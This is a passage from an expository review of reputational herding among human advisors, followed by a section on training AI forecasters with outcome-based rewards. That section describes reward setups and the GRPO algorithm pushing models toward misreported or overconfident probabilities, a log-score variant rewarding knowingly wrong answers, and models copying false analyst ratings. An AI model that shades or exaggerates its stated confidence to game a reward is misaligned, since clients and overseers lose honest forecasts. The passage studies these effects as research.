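An advisor's standing alone does not determine whether concern for reputation makes them bolder or more cautious. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that well-regarded decision makers herd less, because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome harms them less. But in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of risky recommendations, well-regarded advisors can be more cautious than others.

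The table shows whether each condition, on its own, makes advisors bolder or more conservative. Several conditions can apply to the same advisor, and their effects may cancel out.

| Condition | Predicted direction | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor knows no more about her ability than the evaluator, and the outcome always comes out | Toward the expected answer, or vaguer advice | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
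| Only risky advice can fail visibly, and safe advice costs no reputation | Toward the safe option | Lukyanov and Vlasova |
| The advisor privately knows her ability | Away from the expected answer, if the evaluator expects her best estimate | Ottaviani and Sørensen; Avery and Chevalier |
| The evaluator watches her revise the same decision | Too bold at first, then too slow to change | Prendergast and Stole |
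| A decision maker wants to show that she has information of her own | Against the prior and other people's advice | Levy |
| Able advisors make the same errors, and being the only able one carries a large premium | Against the earlier advisor | Effinger and Polborn |
| The closest forecast takes the whole prize | Exaggerates private evidence | Marinovic and colleagues |
| Each further gain in reputation is worth less | Toward advice that reveals little about ability | Davies |
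| Each further gain in reputation is worth more | Toward revealing advice, and sometimes guesses without evidence | Davies; Smirnov and Starkov |
| The advisor is just above the cutoff for keeping her job | Toward advice that reveals little about ability | Davies |
| The advisor is just below that cutoff | Toward a gamble | Davies |

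## Evidence from analysts, organisations and laboratories

Keynes thought that an unconventional failure hurts an investor's reputation more than a conventional one. To test this, a researcher has to compare investors who did equally badly, some through conventional choices and others through unconventional ones. Mutual funds make this comparison possible because their returns, holdings and manager departures are public.

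### Who loses their job after a bold failure

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who had sole charge of a growth or growth-and-income stock fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted managers as dismissed if they left the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's main database or reappeared in charge of less money. By this measure, 15.5% were dismissed in an average year, though some of them probably left by choice.

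Poor returns hurt younger managers more. Underperforming by ten percentage points raised the chance of dismissal by about 7 points for a manager of average age, 44, and by 14 points for one ten years younger. For managers under 45, falling short of the market also mattered much more than beating it, so their payoff was concave, like that of Davies's cautious doctors. Each percentage point below the market raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. At those rates, a young manager who takes a gamble with equal chances of finishing five points above or below the market raises her risk of dismissal by about 3.5 points.

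Chevalier and Ellison then compared managers who had similar returns but different portfolios. They measured how far each fund departed from the average for its type, both in its mix of industries and in the risk that came from its own choices rather than the market. The table shows how many percentage points a portfolio one standard deviation further from the average added to the chance of dismissal.

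| Manager | Unusual industries, trailed the market | Unusual industries, beat the market | Unusual risk, trailed the market | Unusual risk, beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Aged 45 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only three of these figures are statistically reliable: the two for 35-year-olds who trailed the market and the one for 45-year-olds who trailed it with unusual industry choices. These three support Keynes's remark about failure. The estimates for unconventional success could easily be due to chance, so they do not show that young managers also suffer for it.

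Younger managers invested as if they knew about the penalty. A manager ten years younger than average was 11% closer to the norm in her choice of industries and 12% closer in her level of risk.

However, the penalty may have little to do with ability. A company that sells a "growth" fund has more or less promised customers a style of investing, and may dismiss a manager who breaks that promise. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after the press criticised his heavy investment in technology stocks and his later move into cash and bonds. Magellan had beaten 80% of growth funds in the year of the technology investments. Companies may also replace managers to reassure investors. Among funds that had trailed the market, replacing the manager seemed to halve the outflow of money that normally follows bad returns.

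Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after allowing for accuracy, over bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

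Lamont found a similar age pattern among macroeconomic forecasters between 1971 and 1989. As they got older, their forecasts moved further from the consensus. Chevalier and Ellison count this as agreeing with their own results, because the younger forecasters stayed close to the consensus.

All three studies fit Avery and Chevalier's prediction that people herd early in their careers and become bolder once they have learned how able they are. They fit less well with Prendergast and Stole's model, in which the young exaggerate to show that they have good information. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that young fund managers don't yet know whether their information is good. Prendergast and Stole also predict that older managers become reluctant to change their earlier decisions. This needs a different test, because distance from a consensus doesn't measure whether managers stick to their own past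 decisions.

### Why agreement is hard to interpret

Beginners may also stay near the consensus because they know less. An honest forecaster with weak evidence has little reason to depart from it, so the behaviour of young managers and analysts could be partly or wholly honest. Differences in knowledge don't explain the dismissals as easily, because those comparisons account for returns or accuracy.

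A researcher who sees only analysts' forecasts can't tell whether the analysts are imitating each other or responding to the same information. In Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), the finance researcher Jegadeesh gives the example of a company that announces good revenue or profits. Many analysts then raise their forecasts at about the same time, and they would do so even if none of them could see the others' forecasts.

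The same problem affects the evidence on whether bold forecasts are better. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classified a revised earnings forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. Analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer were more likely to be bold, and those who covered many industries were less likely. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding forecasts.

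Cautious analysts wouldn't necessarily do better if they were bolder, since they may lack information that would justify a bolder forecast. Clement and Tse also found stronger evidence that some analysts hold back. If analysts who raise a forecast by ten cents a share still tend to come out too low, they should have raised it further. Revisions were more closely related to the remaining error in herding forecasts than in bold ones, so the herding forecasts left out more of what the analysts knew. But an analyst might leave something out because she underrates her own evidence rather than because she fears for her reputation.

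Temperament could also produce caution. Christoffersen and colleagues found that people with less tolerance for risk made less bold forecasts and stayed closer to the consensus. They attribute this partly to cognitive bias and an intuitive reaction to uncertainty, both of which can occur when nobody is judging the forecaster.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

To tell imitation from agreement, a researcher needs to know what an honest forecast would have been. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced a way to use the outcome to distinguish the two.

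Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn 100 cents a share, but an analyst privately thinks earnings are equally likely to be above or below 120. If she publishes 120, her forecast will be too high half the time. Suppose also that her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cents. If she publishes 110 to stay closer to the consensus, her forecast will be too high about 31% of the time. If she exaggerates and publishes 130, it will be too high about 69% of the time.

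Bernhardt and colleagues calculate how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often forecasts below it turn out too low, then average the two figures. An average below 50% indicates herding, and one above 50% indicates anti-herding. Shared information doesn't distort the result, because an honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low even when other forecasters have the same evidence.

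Taking the average also removes the effect of shocks that nobody foresaw. If a recession makes 80% of all forecasts too high, then 80% of those above the consensus are too high but only 20% of those below it are too low, and the average is still 50%. General optimism cancels out in much the same way, which is useful because Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that brokerages reward optimism. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job. For analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had underwritten, career moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy.

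With this test, Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding, meaning that analysts' forecasts went too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) found the same in Germany in *Do German security analysts herd?*, and Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found it in forecasts of housing starts.

These results are consistent with those of Hong and colleagues, who compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones. Both groups could exaggerate, and the experienced analysts could do so more. But these results count against the idea that analysts as a whole move their forecasts toward the consensus.

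The test can't show why analysts exaggerate. They may be competing for attention, as in the models of forecasting contests. But an overconfident analyst who gives her own evidence too much weight would produce the same result, even if she never thought about her reputation. So would an analyst who makes random errors, because a forecast that is above the consensus by mistake is probably above the outcome too.

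Random errors can make forecasters appear to herd in tests of how they revise their forecasts. If an analyst's forecast is above the consensus by mistake, her next one will probably be lower, so she will seem to be moving toward her colleagues even if she never reads their forecasts. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2017) showed that typical tests can wrongly find herding in various situations where forecasters simply disagree.

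Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, got conflicting results when they applied several tests to the same forecasts. Their data cover nine currencies against the dollar, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency, and run to the end of 2024, starting in some cases in the mid-1990s. The test based on revisions indicated herding in 86% of cases when they assumed that forecasters knew the current consensus, but in 44% when they assumed that forecasters knew only an older one. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, anti-herding in 31% and herding in 18%. Bernhardt and colleagues' test also pointed to anti-herding more often than to herding.

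Allayioti and Garratt attribute disagreement among currency forecasters mainly to differing views, noise and individual errors. They also find that forecasters tend to overreact when they revise, most clearly at the six-month horizon. This overreaction could explain some of the apparent anti-herding. Allowing for many measures of economic and political uncertainty hardly changed the results, although people often assume that forecasters follow one another more closely in uncertain times.

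Another approach uses events that change the number of forecasters. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* starts from a model in which analysts agree more closely as their number grows if they want to match one another, and less closely if they want to stand out. Mergers between brokerages change how many analysts follow a company for reasons largely unrelated to the company. The evidence from these mergers pointed strongly to an incentive to herd, which seems to contradict Bernhardt and colleagues. Both results could be right if analysts want to stay close to one another but overrate their own evidence, which would push their forecasts further apart.

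Bernhardt and colleagues' test would also miss the vague advice that Ottaviani and Sørensen expect from forecasters whose evaluators see through shading. In the sales example, the vague forecast of 123,000 is too high about 51% of the time, so the forecaster looks almost perfectly honest. A researcher would have to see her survey to learn what she left out.

### Advisors whose evidence the experimenter can see

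In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies the evidence and can see how each advisor uses it. Meloso and colleagues built a version of the product-launch problem with coloured balls. Each ball had an outer shell, which the advisor could see, and a hidden core, whose colour she had to predict. The ball came from one of two urns, and she didn't know which. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other their colours were unrelated. An orange shell corresponds to the bad market test, and a blue core to a product that sells. In half the rounds 80% of the cores were blue, and in the rest 60% were.

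Before seeing the ball, each advisor chose either to report the shell honestly or to say "blue" whatever she saw. The evaluator then saw her report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The advisor earned more when the evaluator's estimate was higher, and he earned more when it was accurate. The 94 participants played 64 rounds, changing partners at random. The results below come from the second half, when participants had some experience.

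When 80% of cores were blue, always saying "blue" was the only equilibrium, and advisors chose the honest plan 37% of the time. When 60% were blue, honesty was also an equilibrium, and they chose it 49% of the time. The difference supports the prediction that advisors are more truthful when the state is more uncertain, although they still chose to mislead slightly more than half the time when honesty was an equilibrium.

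Advisors' desire to give the most likely answer can't explain this. When 60% of the cores were blue, an orange shell made an orange core more likely than a blue one, so the honest report was also the advisor's best guess. The rounds with 80% blue cores can't distinguish a desire to be right from a desire to look competent, because both would lead advisors to say "blue".

Distrust is a better explanation. If an evaluator thinks that everyone says "blue", he learns little about an advisor's ability from a wrong "blue", so it does her little harm. With 60% blue cores, an advisor benefits from honesty only if the evaluator believes that more than 57% of advisors are honest. Meloso and colleagues tested this by replacing the evaluators with a computer that treated every report as honest. The share of honest plans rose from 49% to about 66% when 60% of cores were blue, but hardly changed when 80%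 were. A different program, which initially assumed neither honesty nor dishonesty and learned from experience, made no difference in either case.

About 41% of advisors hid orange shells most of the time whether 60% or 80% of cores were blue, and 30% were mostly honest in both cases. Only 15% followed the strategy that is best in theory if evaluators are trusting, which is to be honest at 60% and hide orange shells at 80%. The consistently honest advisors may simply have disliked lying.

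The evaluators didn't work out what the advisors were doing. The table compares the evaluators' average estimates with those Bayes' rule gives for the advisors' actual behaviour. All figures are percentages.

| Report | Evaluators, 60% blue | Bayes' rule, 60% blue | Evaluators, 80% blue | Bayes' rule, 80% blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", right | 54 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| "Blue", wrong | 35 | 40 | 30 | 44 |
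| "Orange", right | 59 | 67 | 59 | 67 |
| "Orange", wrong | 15 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Advisors who saw an orange shell were more likely to hide it when 80% of cores were blue, so a wrong report of "blue" should have counted less against them. Evaluators instead penalised it more. Meloso and colleagues found that this is consistent with evaluators mistaking accuracy for honesty. Most reports of "blue" turn out to be right when most cores are blue, so these evaluators trusted the advisors more even though the advisors were reporting less honestly.

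The evaluators' mistakes reduced the incentive to lie. With 80% blue cores, an advisor who saw an orange shell could expect an estimate of about 45% if she said "blue" and 35% if she told the truth. With perfect evaluators, she would have gained about 22 points by lying, rather than 10, partly because they would have given no credit for a wrong "orange".

The experiment gives the basic reputational model its most direct support, but the advisors' situation was unusual. They met evaluators at random and couldn't build a personal record, so patience could not encourage honesty as it does in Klein and Mylovanov's model. They also lied more than people usually do in laboratory studies of advice, which have repeatedly found more honesty than theory predicts when advisors have a conflict of interest with the client.

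### Committees that want to look able

The bold choice can make people look able. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested this with 282 participants, half in two-person committees and half as evaluators. Each committee could reject a project, which earned nothing, or approve it, with equal chances of gaining 110 or losing 120. Each member had a two in three chance of being able. Able members received a perfectly accurate signal, and the others received a worthless one.

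As in Scharfstein and Stein's model, two able members always got the same signal. If the signals conflicted, approving the project would lose 5 on average, so the committee should reject it. But evaluators saw only the decision and, in some sessions, what the members said about it. They never learned whether the project would have succeeded. Approval made the members look more able because it suggested that both had received good signals.

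In some sessions, the members' pay depended on what the evaluators thought of them. The theory predicted that these committees would approve a third of the projects on which their signals conflicted, and that the other committees would approve none. Both kinds of committee approved some of these projects, at about the same rate. The expected loss from approving them was small compared with the stakes, and members who described themselves as more tolerant of risk were more likely to vote for approval. The experiment therefore does not support the prediction that concern for reputation distorts the decision.

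Making members' pay depend on the evaluators changed how they described the decision. After each vote, members could tell the evaluators how confident they were. When their pay didn't depend on the evaluators, 28% of the statements were "very confident". When it did, 71% were, and expressions of doubt fell from about 8% to 3%. In private, members misreported their signals to each other in less than 1% of cases. This is the united front that Visser and Swank's model describes.

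The theory also implies that evaluators should ignore such statements from members who want to impress them. The evaluators discounted these statements but didn't ignore them. Saying "very confident" rather than expressing doubt raised a member's rating by about 33 points when pay didn't depend on ratings and about 22 points when it did. The evaluators had some reason to take the statements into account, because those from members who wanted to impress them still carried about half as much information about ability as those from members who had no reason to.

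As predicted, evaluators also rated committees more highly for approving projects. In sessions where members couldn't make statements, approval added about 15 points to a member's rating when pay didn't depend on ratings and 10 points when it did. When pay did depend on ratings, this gain was worth more to members than the expected loss from approving a project on conflicting signals. Committees would therefore have earned the most on average by approving every such project, but they approved only some.

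Other laboratory work supports Prendergast and Stole's prediction that people become reluctant to change course. Renes and Visser describe an experiment by Berg and colleagues (2009) in which people stuck to a wrong decision, and a wish to look well informed explained this better than a desire for consistency did. They also report Falk and Zimmermann's (2017) finding that consistent choices earned people a better reputation but could make their decisions worse.

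### Defensive decisions in administration and medicine

Managers report that they often choose an option because it protects them. For *C.Y.A.* (2019), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. They called a decision defensive if the manager thought another option was better for the organisation but chose one that would protect the manager if something went wrong. About 80% of the managers reported at least one defensive decision, and on average about a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive.

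These figures come from one organisation and depend on people's willingness to admit to such decisions. They show that many managers knowingly put their own protection first, which is close to the definition of conservative advice. They don't show whether those managers feared looking incompetent, breaking a rule or taking the blame for someone else's mistake. They also don't show how often a failure of the protective option would have stayed hidden.

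Medicine allows a better test, because not all patients can sue their doctors. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US military health system. Active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their family members could. At civilian hospitals, both groups could sue. When the military closed some of its hospitals, more patients had to use civilian ones, so more active-duty patients gained the right to sue, which their family members already had.

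Frakes and Gruber compared how treatment changed for the two groups and found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The closures weren't a response to the patients' medical needs, so the comparison is more convincing than asking doctors whether they practise defensively.

In medicine, the choice that protects the doctor is often to do more, because a missed tumour may lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary scan rarely does. The threat of a lawsuit means a doctor needs to be more confident before she leaves out a test. She would respond this way even if everyone already knew exactly how able she was.

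## What AI forecasters learn when they are scored on outcomes

A training reward, like the threat of a lawsuit, can change advice even when no reputation is at stake. Developers can score every forecast because they observe the outcome whatever the model predicted. What the model learns depends on how they calculate the score and how the training algorithm uses it.

### A score that removes the reason to shade

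The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 that a product will sell scores 0.04 if it sells and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.50 always scores 0.25.

Suppose a model's evidence puts the chance of success at 0.63, which was the consultant's estimate after a bad test when four in five products sell. If the model reports *r*, its expected score is

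0.63 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.37 × *r*² = 0.63 × 0.37 + (*r* − 0.63)².

The first term on the right, about 0.23, comes from the event's uncertainty, and no report can reduce it. The second term is zero only if the model reports 0.63. Reporting the prior of 0.80 adds (0.80 − 0.63)², or about 0.03, and so does exaggerating the bad news by reporting 0.46. The Brier score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, unlike an evaluator's judgment of ability, so shading the forecast in either direction makes the expected score worse.

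A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. The Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, are both proper, but they penalize misreporting differently. If a forecaster believes an event has a 63% probability, reporting 99% worsens its expected score about 4.5 times as much as reporting 80% under the Brier score, and about 14 times as much under the logarithmic score.

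### A reward for the right call

Developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives success a probability of 0.63, its average reward is 0.63 for predicting success and 0.37 for predicting failure. It therefore predicts success even after a bad test, as the herding consultant did.

The reward causes the model's advice, so an evaluator who judged failed warnings less harshly would change what the consultant advises but not what the model does.

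Asking for a probability doesn't help if the reward depends only on which side of 0.50 it falls, since 0.51 and 0.99 then get the same reward. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept this kind of accuracy as a sanity check but not as the main measure of a forecaster.

A model can also often earn a right-or-wrong reward with little or poor reasoning, because a yes-or-no question has only two answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main difficulties of training forecasters, along with the noise in outcomes and the scarcity of similar past events.

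Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the right-or-wrong reward but added a Brier score. Their model gives an answer and a confidence level, and it earns 1 for a correct answer minus the squared error of its confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports that probability honestly, its expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

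Predicting success with 63% confidence therefore scores 0.40 on average, and predicting failure with 37% confidence scores 0.14. After a bad test, the model still gives the expected answer, but with 63% confidence instead of the 90% that a good test would justify, so the client can tell what the test showed.

This doesn't work with every proper score. If the added term is the logarithmic score, a well-calibrated answer with 63% confidence earns about 0.63 − 0.66 = −0.03 on average. A nonsense answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Damani and colleagues proved that the Brier version avoids this problem, as do suitably scaled versions of other scores that have a worst possible value.

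The method was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, using factual questions, some of which had the paragraphs containing the answer removed. Accuracy was about the same with either reward, at 63.0% for right-or-wrong training and 62.1% for the combined reward. But the calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right, was 0.37 with right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the combined reward. On other sets of questions, right-or-wrong training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward cut it to 0.21. The experiment shows that the combined reward can teach a model to express doubt, but not that it improves forecasts of future events, because the questions already had settled answers.

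### What training on real events achieves

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events, using the Brier score to score its forecasts. They trained it on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and then on about 100,000 more that they had generated automatically. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date. It saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each because repeating them had led it to memorise the outcomes.

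On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Market prices were still much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151.

In theory, the same report is best under any proper score, but a model trained on a limited number of questions may never learn to give it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model five times on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the score. Two of the scores belong to the "beta" family, which lets the designer choose where errors count most. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 0.50. The table shows the results on 965 held-out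 questions. The last column is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
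| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

All five scores improved the forecasts, and four gave similar results. The exception, Beta(8,8), is the closest to a right-or-wrong reward. Only about 0.4% of its weight lies above 0.80, so a model whose actual estimate is 0.63 can expect almost the same score whether it reports 0.80 or 0.99. A proper score can therefore give a model very little incentive to distinguish a likely event from a near-certain one. This may explain the poor calibration, though most of the comparison rests on a single training run per score.

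Training also lowered many forecasts. The lower forecasts were not necessarily too cautious, because only 28.5% of the events in the test happened. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 71.5% of the time, and one that always forecast 27%, the rate in the training data, would have had a Brier score of about 0.20. The trained models scored better than that and ranked events better than the original model, so they had learned more than how often events happen overall.

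#### Evidence the model never looked for

Like an inexperienced analyst, a model may also stay close to the expected answer because it has little information. If it never finds the market test, 0.80 is its actual estimate.

The forecaster can miss the test and still be perfectly calibrated, because four in five products sell and it can forecast 0.80 every time. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, where giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If a forecaster instead gives five front-runners 10% each and one of them wins, the forecast is more useful but looks worse calibrated.

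A model that leaves out the test evidence has a worse (higher) expected Brier score. If it always forecasts 0.80, its expected score is 0.160, compared with 0.143 if it reads the test and reports honestly. Outcome training therefore rewards a model for finding evidence as well as for reporting it.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search a news archive, read articles and give probabilities for the possible outcomes of a question. The model repeats this on several dates before the answer is known. They proved that its shortfall under a proper score is the sum of an information gap, the loss from failing to find available evidence, and a reporting gap, the loss from giving a probability that doesn't match the evidence it found. Herding by an informed advisor would appear in the reporting gap.

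Training cut the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores add up the errors on every possible outcome, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. To see where the gains came from, Ye and colleagues had models make forecasts from evidence that other models had gathered, and found that both gaps had narrowed.

### Why forecasts can drift toward 0 and 1

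In some of these experiments, long training with a popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), made forecasts too extreme even though the score was proper. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage over the average by the spread of scores in the group, and this division caused the extreme forecasts.

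Suppose an event has a 63% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are scattered closely around 0.63. If the event happens, a forecast one percentage point higher improves the Brier score by about 0.0074. If it doesn't, the higher forecast worsens the score by about 0.0126. The improvement is smaller but more frequent, so the two effects cancel (0.63 × 0.0074 = 0.37 × 0.0126). On average, the forecasts stay where they are.

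For an event with a 63% chance, dividing by the spread makes training's upward and downward pushes on the forecasts the same size. The upward push comes 63% of the time, so the forecasts rise. According to a formula from Ye and colleagues, the algorithm behaves as if the right answer were 0.74 when the forecasts are at 0.63, 0.83 when they reach 0.74, and 0.89 when they reach 0.83. Forecasts for an event with a 37% chance drift toward zero in the same way.

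Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed this with a toy model that could give any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They gave it 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. Standard GRPO drove the answers to 0.99 for every category above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. The calibration error was 0.24, and it fell to 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. The result was similar when they trained a language model to predict the effects of switching off genes. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

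A client loses the same information from this drift as from herding. Forecasts that should be 0.90 after a good test and 0.63 after a bad one both end up at 0.99. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because each forecast stays on the same side of 0.50. In the toy experiment, accuracy was 75% with or without the division.

In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. One model's reasoning described it as very unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and its forecast was exactly zero. Without the division, some answers mixed Chinese with English or became gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers, and in a longer run with these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

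Ye and colleagues showed that, with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another, as well as cause overconfidence. In their experiments, the distortion made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

Models without this training often have the opposite fault. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge toward 0.50, forecasting perhaps 0.60 for an event whose true chance is 0.85. They think this probably comes from preference training, in which developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, but they didn't test that explanation. They correct the hedging by using a fitted curve to move forecasts away from 0.50. This hedging differs from herding, because if the consensus is 0.85, a forecast of 0.60 moves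 away from it.

Developers can also encourage extreme forecasts when they choose which model to keep. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test of political questions that depend on one election with two equally likely winners. In the simplest case, where the election settles every question, an honest model forecasts 0.50 throughout and scores 0.25. A model that treats one candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1. Its expected score is 0.50, twice as bad, yet it beats the honest model half the time. If developers test many models and keep the best scorer, they will probably choose an overconfident model that happened to be right. Forecasting contests create the same incentive. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether current models forecast this way.

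### Do models follow the consensus?

None of these results shows that models copy other forecasters. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested copying directly with 8,868 company reports by stock analysts. Each report opens with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The researchers gave language models the original report, the report without its opening sentence, or the report with its rating replaced by a false one, then asked the models for their own rating.

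OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when it couldn't see the rating and 94.6% when it could. When shown a false rating, it matched that rating 33.5% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened anyway, but GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases without a rating, so the false rating must have changed its answer in at least about 21% of cases. Across all the models, the share matching the false rating ranged from about 11% to 60%. The lowest figure is no higher than that model's ordinary rate of disagreement, so it isn't evidence that the model followed false ratings.

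The analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish, but only 30% deserved it by Hu and Zhao's measure of later returns. The analysts were right 33% of the time, whereas rating every company neutral would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5 did about equally well with and without the analysts' ratings, but seeing the ratings raised the accuracy of several smaller models from about 27% to about 33%.

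Hu and Zhao didn't compare models before and after outcome training, so their results can't show that it causes copying. An analyst's rating is also evidence, and a reader who knew nothing about the analysts' record might reasonably give it some weight. Alternatively, instruction or preference training may have taught the models to follow opinions in the text they read. Hu and Zhao reduced the copying with further preference training, using pairs in which the preferred answer ignored the analyst's opinion and gave the rating that later returns justified. That reduction doesn't show what caused the copying in the first place.

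In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied consensus-following that came from the instructions. They asked 13 models to forecast companies' earnings per share from quarterly reports. In one version, the models gave their own forecast. In the other, they started from the average analyst forecast and proposed an adjustment, which the prompt told them to keep close to zero unless they had strong evidence.

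The second version raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error by 10.8 per share. The models were following the prompt, so they hadn't learned this anchoring from outcomes or human preferences. The prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction. If the models kept to that limit, the analysts' average must have been far from the reported earnings in some cases, and a few extreme companies could account for much of the increase in error. Anchoring hardly changed how often the models beat the median analyst, but they beat the best analyst about 7 percentage points less often.

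Models may also copy market prices. Paleka and colleagues point out that many test questions come from betting sites, where people have often been posting forecasts for months or years. A model could have seen those forecasts in its training data or find them in a search. If it copied them, a claim that it matches human forecasters would be circular. Paleka and colleagues present this as a risk and didn't measure how often it happens.

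Shared data makes this kind of copying possible, and outcome training would encourage it. In the 2025 test by Turtel and colleagues, training on news cut the original model's Brier score by 0.025, while repeating the market price would have cut it by 0.064. A model that could see the price and was trained on the Brier score would therefore quickly learn to rely on the price.

### When following the consensus is sensible

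Relying on a good consensus isn't herding if the forecast is still the model's honest estimate. Suppose the market puts a product's chance of success at 0.80, and the model has found the bad test. If the traders don't know about the test, the model should still forecast 0.63. But if they have already allowed for it, 0.80 is correct, and a forecast of 0.63 would count the same evidence twice.

The forecast alone doesn't show which case applies. One test is whether combining the model's forecasts with the consensus beats the consensus alone. Alur and colleagues ran this test on 1,610 questions from an active betting market. Their system did slightly worse than the market price, but a combination of the two did better than the price. The system's forecasts therefore contained information that the price lacked, and that information would have been lost if the system had repeated the price.

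The betting results in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues suggest that their trained model would have done well to follow the market when prices were near 0% or 100% and to rely more on its own forecasts when the outcome was less certain. They simulated a one-share bet on every event in the test, betting for the event if the model's forecast was above the market price and against it if the forecast was below. The bets cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52. Almost all of the profit came from questions on which the market put the chance between 40% and 60%, where the bets succeeded about 12 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the price was near 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance.

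In principle, training with a proper score should teach a model how to weigh the market price against its other information, because the best forecast uses everything the model knows, including the price and how reliable prices have been. The outcome-training experiments described here gave models news instead of market prices, so they don't show whether models learn to weigh the two correctly.

A model that repeats the market price is accurate but useless to a client who can already see that price. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd. If the crowd's Brier score were subtracted from the model's, a model that copies the crowd would score zero. The subtraction would also preserve the incentive for honesty, provided the model can't affect the crowd's forecast.

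### Agreement without copying

Several AI forecasters can agree even if none of them has seen the others' answers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often models make mistakes on the same questions. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors say nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. If *N* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

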